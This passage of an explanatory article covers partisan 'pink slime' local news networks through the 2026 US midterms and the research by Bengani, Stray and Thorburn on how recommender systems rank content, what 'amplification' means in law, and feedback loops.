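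Bengani responds to doubts about reach by suggesting that the sites may not need a national audience. In the 2024 report she argued that recent elections have been close enough for a small share of voters to decide them, and that the network repeats messages people also hear on talk radio, in religious media and on social platforms. It might therefore be enough to sway "small pockets of voters" in important counties. None of the studies above rules this out, since a national sample in which 3.7 percent of people visited a site provides very little information about any one county, but there is no direct evidence for it either. A proper test would compare similar districts with and without the mailed papers, which none of this research does.

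### Networks on the left, and the 2026 midterms

Timpone has denied that his sites have any political leaning. The Tow Center has found Democrats using the same tactics, although most of the pink slime sites it had counted by early 2024 belonged to the Metric Media network.

Courier Newsroom, which Sarah Grevy Gotfredsen examined for the Tow Center's compiled report, is harder to classify. Its original funder, ACRONYM, was a liberal group that did not disclose its donors. But Courier openly calls itself left-leaning, while the Metric Media sites hide their purpose. The Tow Center treats Courier as a test of whether partisan local news can be transparent.

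Star Spangled Media fits the label better. In 2022 its Main Street Sentinel spent over $1.4 million on Facebook and Instagram adverts, mostly aimed at people in Michigan, and disappeared shortly after the midterms. Its ad spending was close to the $1.6 million in PAC payments that Bengani had traced to the Metric Media network before the same elections.

The company returned in 2024 with the Morning Mirror, which advertised articles about Democrats running for state legislatures. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Star Spangled Media petitioned lawmakers for press status* (2024) presents evidence linking it to Forward Majority, a Democratic PAC. The adverts covered 29 of the PAC's 31 target districts in three states, and 22 draft adverts contained image files with names beginning "FwdMaj". The advertising agency had posted the advert before the site published the article in 46 of 53 cases.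 Forward Majority and the agency did not respond to the Tow Center. Arizona's campaign finance regulator accepted that the Morning Mirror was a news entity, but declined to exempt its owner from disclosure rules because the regulator could not tell how the site produced its political articles.

Emily Bell, the Tow Center's director, admitted in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s "Pink Slime Never Went Away" (2025) that she and many colleagues had first thought these networks too ineffective to compete with independent journalism. She now called partisan news a predominant force in campaigning. Her article has no audience figures, but it describes influence that needs few readers. Timpone had sent public universities more than a hundred records requests for course syllabi. Texas Scorecard, an outlet that Dunn chairs, had filed 94 requests with Texas A&M University since late 2022, and the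 campus newspaper reported that the university's regents often used Texas Scorecard's stories to pressure administrators.

Democratic money was prominent by the midterms of November 2026. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove "pink slime" news is bipartisan*, Kali Bomeli counted more than sixty partisan sites posing as local news in Ohio alone. Democratic groups spent over $1 million on Facebook adverts for stories from one of them, TiffinOhio.net, between early August and election day. Its publisher had worked on Democratic campaigns, and the Tow Center could not verify the identities of its four reporters. On the other side, the Los Angeles Times linked the Buckeye Bulletin to a conservative donor organisation in California. The Democrat Amy Acton won the governorship, but her win is no better evidence of the sites' influence than the Republican defeats of 2022.

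Chatbots have since given these sites a way to reach people who never visit them. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that almost half of leading chatbots' answers about the midterms referred to pink slime sites, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin that were targeting key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The 2020 browsing study could not have measured this kind of exposure, and a count of citations does not show whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

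## Explaining recommender systems with Jonathan Stray and Luke Thorburn

When a politician shares a pink slime story on Facebook, a recommender system determines which users see it. In 2022 and 2023, Bengani wrote a series of articles about these systems with Jonathan Stray and Luke Thorburn. Stray is a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and teaches in the Columbia dual-degree program that Bengani completed. Thorburn was a doctoral researcher at King's College London. All three signed each article.

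### How a feed chooses its posts

Platforms keep the details of their algorithms secret. In *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), Thorburn, Bengani and Stray pieced together the common design from company blogs, academic papers by platform employees, news investigations and leaked documents. They describe a pipeline that starts with every available item and ends with the short list, or "slate", that a user sees.

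Moderation is the first step. Automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them so that a later step can rank them lower. Moderation usually removes the same items for everyone, while the later steps depend on the user.

Candidate generation then cuts possibly millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user. On a service built around following, these are mostly new posts from accounts the user follows. YouTube's homepage also has to search videos from accounts the user doesn't follow, so it uses a smaller, less compute-intensive version of the model that later ranks the candidates.

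At the ranking stage, the platform scores each candidate with a formula called a value model and sorts the candidates by score. Most of the formula is a weighted sum. Machine learning models trained on past behaviour estimate how likely this user is to like, comment on or share this item, and the platform multiplies each probability by a weight for how much it values that action. It also adds or subtracts "integrity signals", such as the probability that the item is low-quality news. A simple value model with invented weights might be:

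score = P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) − 10 × P(low quality)

Here is how it would score two invented posts:

| | P(like) | P(comment) | P(share) | P(low quality) | Score before penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The user is twice as likely to like post A, but post B leads before the penalty because comments and shares carry more weight. If all three actions had a weight of 1, A would lead by 0.23 to 0.19. The penalty takes 0.40 off B's score and puts A ahead, but B would have kept its lead if the penalty weight were below 7.5. The order depends on the platform's choice of weights as well as on the posts and the user.

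Platforms choose the weights in several ways. Facebook personalises them, and Instagram gives a negative weight to a click on "See Fewer Posts Like This". Google and LinkedIn have used software to find the weights that maximise another measure, such as how many users keep coming back.

Ranking scores each item separately, so the top of the list may contain ten posts about the same scandal. Re-ranking corrects for this by adjusting the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalises successive posts from the same author. A separate recommender picks the adverts.

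### Whether platforms still work this way

The large platforms that have published details mostly do. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in September 2025. For each visit to the main feed, X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, predicts 15 kinds of engagement for each, and combines the predictions in a weighted sum. It then multiplies some scores by further factors. By default, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow has its score multiplied by 0.75 twice, which leaves about 56 percent of it. X filters out posts both before and after scoring.

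The release left out the ranking model and the real weights, and the public code sets all thirty weights to zero. An outsider could see that X used a formula like the one above but could not calculate a real post's score.

X published a rewritten version of its recommendation algorithm in January 2026 and a set of weights in August. Li and Gao (2026) write in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the new version still uses a weighted sum. The weight for a reply fell from 13.5 in 2023, when a reply was worth 27 likes, to 5.0. The weights don't explain the predictions they multiply. Gregor Wiedemann considers the newer code less transparent than it looks because a model based on X's Grok now controls the selection (*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Leibniz Institute for Media Research).

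Li and Gao also question using a sum at all, since many expected likes can make up for few expected replies. They rebuilt the 2023 system and tested 2,083 sets of weights in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Nearly three quarters of the sets shifted exposure towards posts linking to low-credibility sites. Holding back posts that were unlikely to attract replies or quotes worked better, and a strict setting cut the share of exposure going to posts with low-credibility links by about 8 percent. However, the users were simulated, and only about 3 percent of the posts had a credibility label.

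Meta has also kept the staged design. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes early and late ranking stages for Facebook's short videos, with a "final value formula" at the end.

Some newer systems merge the stages. *TGR* (2026) calls the staged pipeline the industry's shared blueprint for a decade, but lists several systems that replace part or all of it. One of them, OneRec, from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, uses a single generative model to find and rank videos. By 2025 it handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps, according to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025). Such systems are now exceptions to the 2022 article's claim that all recommenders work on the same basic principles. But OneRec learns from a reward model that scores its recommendations, so Kuaishou still has to decide what counts as a good one.

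### What people choose and what they want

A recommender that learns from clicks and watch time treats people's choices as evidence of what they want, an inference economists call revealed preference. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani criticised this inference in a March 2022 article. CHAI's *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (2022) summarises their point that we can't learn what someone wants, or what is best for them, by watching their choices.

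Their other articles give examples of the problem. If a platform makes its "like" button bigger, people press it more often, though they presumably enjoy the posts no more than before. Someone may open a newspaper article because a fellow partisan posted it with a dismissive comment. The recommender records a click, just as it would for a reader who agreed with the article.

In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) suggest that the easiest alternative for researchers who study political opinions is to "simply ask people what they think". A platform can also ask its users.

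Meta now shows a random sample of Reels viewers a one-question survey about how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the answers, only 48.3 percent of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules were correct. Very few viewings come with a survey answer, so Meta trained a model to predict the answers and added the predictions to its value formula. The share of correct matches rose to 63.2 percent. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent and total engagement by 5.2 percent.

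This is only a partial move away from revealed preference. The new model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions of behaviour, so for most viewings Meta is still inferring what people want from what they do. Engagement and satisfaction both rose in Meta's test, so the company did not have to choose between them, but the two can conflict. Li and Gao cite a 2025 audit of X by Smitha Milli and colleagues, which found that the algorithm amplified divisive content that users said they did not want. Milli had given feedback on the 2022 article about preferences.

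Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that researchers usually justify recommenders as a way to satisfy users' preferences, but have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related. A survey gives better evidence than clicks of what someone prefers, but it cannot establish that getting it makes them better off, and a question about whether a video matches someone's interests isn't designed to. The criticism therefore applies to Meta's surveys as well as to its click data.

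### Three meanings of "amplification"

By 2022 lawmakers in the United States and Europe were considering several laws that referred to the "amplification" of harmful content, but none of the drafts defined the word precisely. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* (2022), Stray, Thorburn and Bengani reviewed how people used the word and found three main meanings. They then imagined a judge with access to a platform's internal data who had to decide whether amplification had taken place.

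One meaning of "amplification" is that an algorithm gave content more reach than it would have had under a different design. The judge must then choose which design to compare it with, because different comparisons can correctly give opposite results. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3 percent of users see a post. If a chronological feed would have shown it to 2 percent, the algorithm multiplied its reach by 1.5. If the platform's previous algorithm would have shown it to 3.3 percent, the current one reduced its reach, with a ratio of 0.91.

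A chronological feed gives more exposure to accounts that post often and doesn't filter out spam, so it is less neutral than it may look. A list of every new item on YouTube or Spotify would be useless.

Twitter could measure a ratio like this because it had kept 1 percent of its users on a chronological timeline since 2016. Its researchers found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream political right more than the left in six of seven countries. They also warned that the result could depend on the method, since whole parties could differ in amplification even though the amplification of individual politicians had no association with party.

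Most platforms have no such comparison group, so someone would have to simulate the alternative feed and guess how people would have posted on it. The court would also need to decide whether to count views, clicks or shares, and how large an increase would be enough. Many of the researchers who could advise the court work for the platforms or closely with them.

The comparison is easier when the code contains an explicit boost. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. To see what the checkmark did, anyone could have compared that system with the same code without the multiplier. The boosts no longer run in the 2025 code. The ranking model still receives the checkmark as an input, but X has not released the model, so the code doesn't show whether a checkmark raises or lowers a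 score.

People also use "amplified" when they mean "shown". The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, a US bill, covered making information more prominent "with respect to other information". But a page has limited space, so showing one item always means leaving out another. If amplifying means showing, a law against amplifying a type of content comes close to banning it, and a platform could be liable just for failing to suppress something. Stray and colleagues thought such a law might violate the right to free speech in the US Constitution.

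Other definitions say amplification means showing people things they did not ask for, or showing them things for reasons they cannot see. The proposed Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act exempted rankings that a reasonable user would find obvious, such as by date or average rating, and results that a user had "specifically" searched for. It is often hard to say what someone asked for. A user who searches for "politics" may or may not intend to see conspiracy theories about politicians. People also use recommenders so that they don't have to request each item. Explaining the algorithm may not show why a post spread, because that also depends on what many users did.

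The article recommends dropping the word and stating the concern directly:

| Concern | Clearer statement | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | X had Y percent more reach in this system than it would have had in that one | Brakes on sharing, or extra moderation above a set reach |
| Control | The user did not ask for X, or could not control whether it appeared | A chronological option, or ranking software from other companies |
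| Transparency | The user does not know why X appeared | Required explanations, or a body that sets disclosure standards |

Legislators sometimes leave a term undefined on purpose so that judges can apply the law sensibly to each case. The article accepts this but argues that it works only when the law's purpose is clear, and with amplification it often isn't. The clearer statement about reach doesn't settle which comparison a judge should use, but whoever drafts the law has to name one.

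None of the four US bills the article discussed became law. The two above lapsed, along with the DISCOURSE Act and the Health Misinformation Act, when that Congress ended in January 2023. Later that year, in Gonzalez v. Google, the US Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for what their users post, also covers algorithmic recommendations.

The EU's Digital Services Act did become law, and it requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations in plain language. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed not based on profiling, and must assess and reduce the risks their recommenders create. The first two duties address transparency and control without requiring anyone to prove that an algorithm amplified a post.

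In August 2022, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani returned to disclosure in *A Menu of Recommender Transparency Options*. The paper starts from the problem that users often don't know why they are seeing an item, and the public and policymakers don't understand how feeds are produced.

### From filter bubbles to feedback loops

The 2023 article makes a similar criticism of the terms "filter bubble", "echo chamber" and "rabbit hole". All three describe environments that narrow the information people encounter, but researchers measure them in incompatible ways. One study of filter bubbles measured how much of people's news reading came from sites with the opposite political slant. Another measured the average slant of the videos that YouTube recommended. If one study found a bubble and the other did not, their results would not necessarily conflict.

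Stray and colleagues propose studying feedback loops between what users engage with, what the recommender shows them, and what they think. For example, someone might watch slightly more videos from their own political side. The recommender then shows them more of these videos, their opinions move towards the views in them, and they choose such videos even more often. Researchers can test each of these steps separately.

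Under this definition, a one-sided feed does not create a loop unless it changes the viewer's opinions, preferences or emotions. The algorithm can be only partly responsible for a loop, since it controls just the step from engagement to recommendations. The other two steps depend on psychology and on the rest of the person's life. A loop may level off, perhaps because re-ranking preserves some variety or because friends and family also influence the viewer.

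The article found some evidence for all three steps. The evidence was strongest for the first, because bots that watch one kind of video on YouTube or TikTok tend to get more of it. Bots can exaggerate this effect because real people watch less consistently.

There was less evidence that feeds change what people think. Facebook had raised voter turnout with a message at the top of the feed, and had changed the emotions in users' posts by altering what they saw, but most studies of political media found small average effects. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn suggested that these averages might be misleading because a few people may be affected strongly, or because the effects may build up over years.

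People's tendency to choose material they agree with also turned out to be weak on average. One study found that visitors to white supremacist sites were twice as likely as Yahoo News visitors to read the New York Times in the same month.

They knew of no study that had tested the whole loop with real users, so they outlined one. To find out whether a video site pushes people towards violent extremism, researchers would rate how extreme each video is and survey users about their sympathy for political violence. They would then run three experiments over about six months. In the first, a browser extension would secretly engage with extreme videos to see whether the recommendations changed. In the second, they would alter what people saw and repeat the survey. In the third, they would check whether people whose views had shifted now watched different things. For ethical reasons, the researchers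 should perhaps only make feeds less extreme than normal.

Later work supports the complaint about terminology. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (2026), Albert, Leysen and colleagues analysed 40 studies and found that researchers were looking for filter bubbles in three places: what the algorithm showed, what users did and what users preferred. These correspond closely to the three parts of the loop. But the review also found that researchers focus too narrowly on the algorithm and pay less attention to interface design, the stock of available items and the people who intervene in recommendations. The loop has no separate place for these either, although a researcher could study them as influences on what users see.

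The newer experiments mostly test whether what people see changes what they think, and they have found little effect. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount of content from like-minded sources in Facebook users' feeds and found no measurable change in attitudes, as Li and Gao report. The field experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources around the 2020 election also found no effect on many of its outcomes. These results count against a strong loop for the average adult over a few months, but they are weaker evidence about small groups or effects that take years. Both experiments also removed content from the feeds of existing users, so they don't show how the feeds had already affected them.
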